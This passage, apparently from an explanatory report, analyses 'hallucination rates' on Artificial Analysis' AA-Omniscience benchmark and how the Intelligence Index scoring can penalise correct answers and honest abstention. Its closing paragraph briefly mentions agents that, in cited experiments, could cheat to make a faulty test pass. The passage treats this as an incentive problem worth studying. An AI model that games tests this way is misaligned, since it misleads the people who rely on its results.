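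Some newer models guess much less. Artificial Analysis calculates a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions a model does not get right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists rates of 4% for two versions of Gemini 4. The questions changed in between, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The drop suggests that Google now trains its models to abstain, but it does not show that the paper was the reason. A low rate also does not show that a model can answer many questions correctly. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

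The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore around 57%, meaning that when it does not answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it declines to answer.

These measures only slightly affect the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The formula can also lower a top model's score when it gets more answers right. If Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1% of its responses from abstentions into right answers, its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, would rise from 57% to 60%. The two measures' combined contribution to its index score would fall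 slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00.

Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the other components, which include tests of coding and office work. A coding test that counts only successful work gives zero both to an agent that reports it could not finish and to one that submits broken code. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it defended scoring code differently from factual answers, arguing that a model should never make up facts but that an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work. That argument is reasonable when someone will notice that the code doesn't work, but the scoring creates a poor incentive for agents like those in Vaid's experiments, which could either report a faulty test or cheat to make it pass.
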